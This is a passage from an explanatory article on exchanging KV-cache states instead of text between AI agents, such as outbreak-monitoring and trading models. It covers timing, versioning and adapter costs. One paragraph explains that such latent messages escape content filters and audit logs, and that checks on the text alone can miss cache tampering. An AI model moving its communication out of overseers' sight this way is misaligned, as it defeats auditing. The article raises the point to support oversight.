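Suppose that sending the correct states instead of states from another outbreak improves results by 20 points between the clinical models, but by only two points from the clinical model to the trading model. Specialisation would be the likely cause of the difference. If sending the same information as text closed most of the gap, the trading model would be able to make the necessary distinction, and the problem would be in the adapter.

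### Readable records and model versions

According to Liu, sending states saves time only if the time saved on writing and reading text exceeds the time needed to set up the transfer and to send, convert and insert the states. If the connection carries 100 megabits per second and the sender writes 50 tokens per second (both speeds are invented), a 27-megabyte cache takes 2.2 seconds to send. Writing a 1,000-token explanation takes 20 seconds, while writing a 40-token warning takes less than a second. Caches could therefore speed up long exchanges between agents, but a short outbreak warning is quicker to send as text.

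A cache is harder to check afterwards than a text warning because it consists of millions of numbers instead of words anyone can read. Even shorthand leaves words that investigators can try to decode. Cárdenas Piepereit points out that an operator who switches to internal states to save money also stops content filters and audit logs from reading the messages, intentionally or not. A cache of a patient's record may also expose private details, and a gateway can't delete a name from it as it could from text.

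Sending both text and states is a possible compromise, which Liu recommends when outsiders must be able to audit the exchange. But the text and states may not match, and Liu cites evidence that checks on the text alone can miss tampering with the cache. In the method of Wu and colleagues, the sender already writes a draft, which engineers can store as a partial record. Because the sender still generates text, much of the saving in computation is lost.

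Exchanging states also ties the link to particular versions of both models. An agent that writes plain English can usually switch to a newer model without changes at the other end. With states, an update to either model can make the adapter wrong without any visible error. Chen and colleagues' method needs a new adapter for every pair and direction, as with direct translators between fields, so replacing one of ten models means retraining 18 adapters. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a method that maps all caches into one shared space, which could reduce the 18 to two. Engineers also need access to both models' internals, which companies that sell their models as an online service generally don't give.

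Latent communication therefore makes most sense between agents that run on the same open model, belong to one organisation and exchange long messages all day, such as a hospital's own monitoring agents. It is less suited to a monthly warning to a trading desk, because it would save little computation and both sides may later have to prove what the warning contained.
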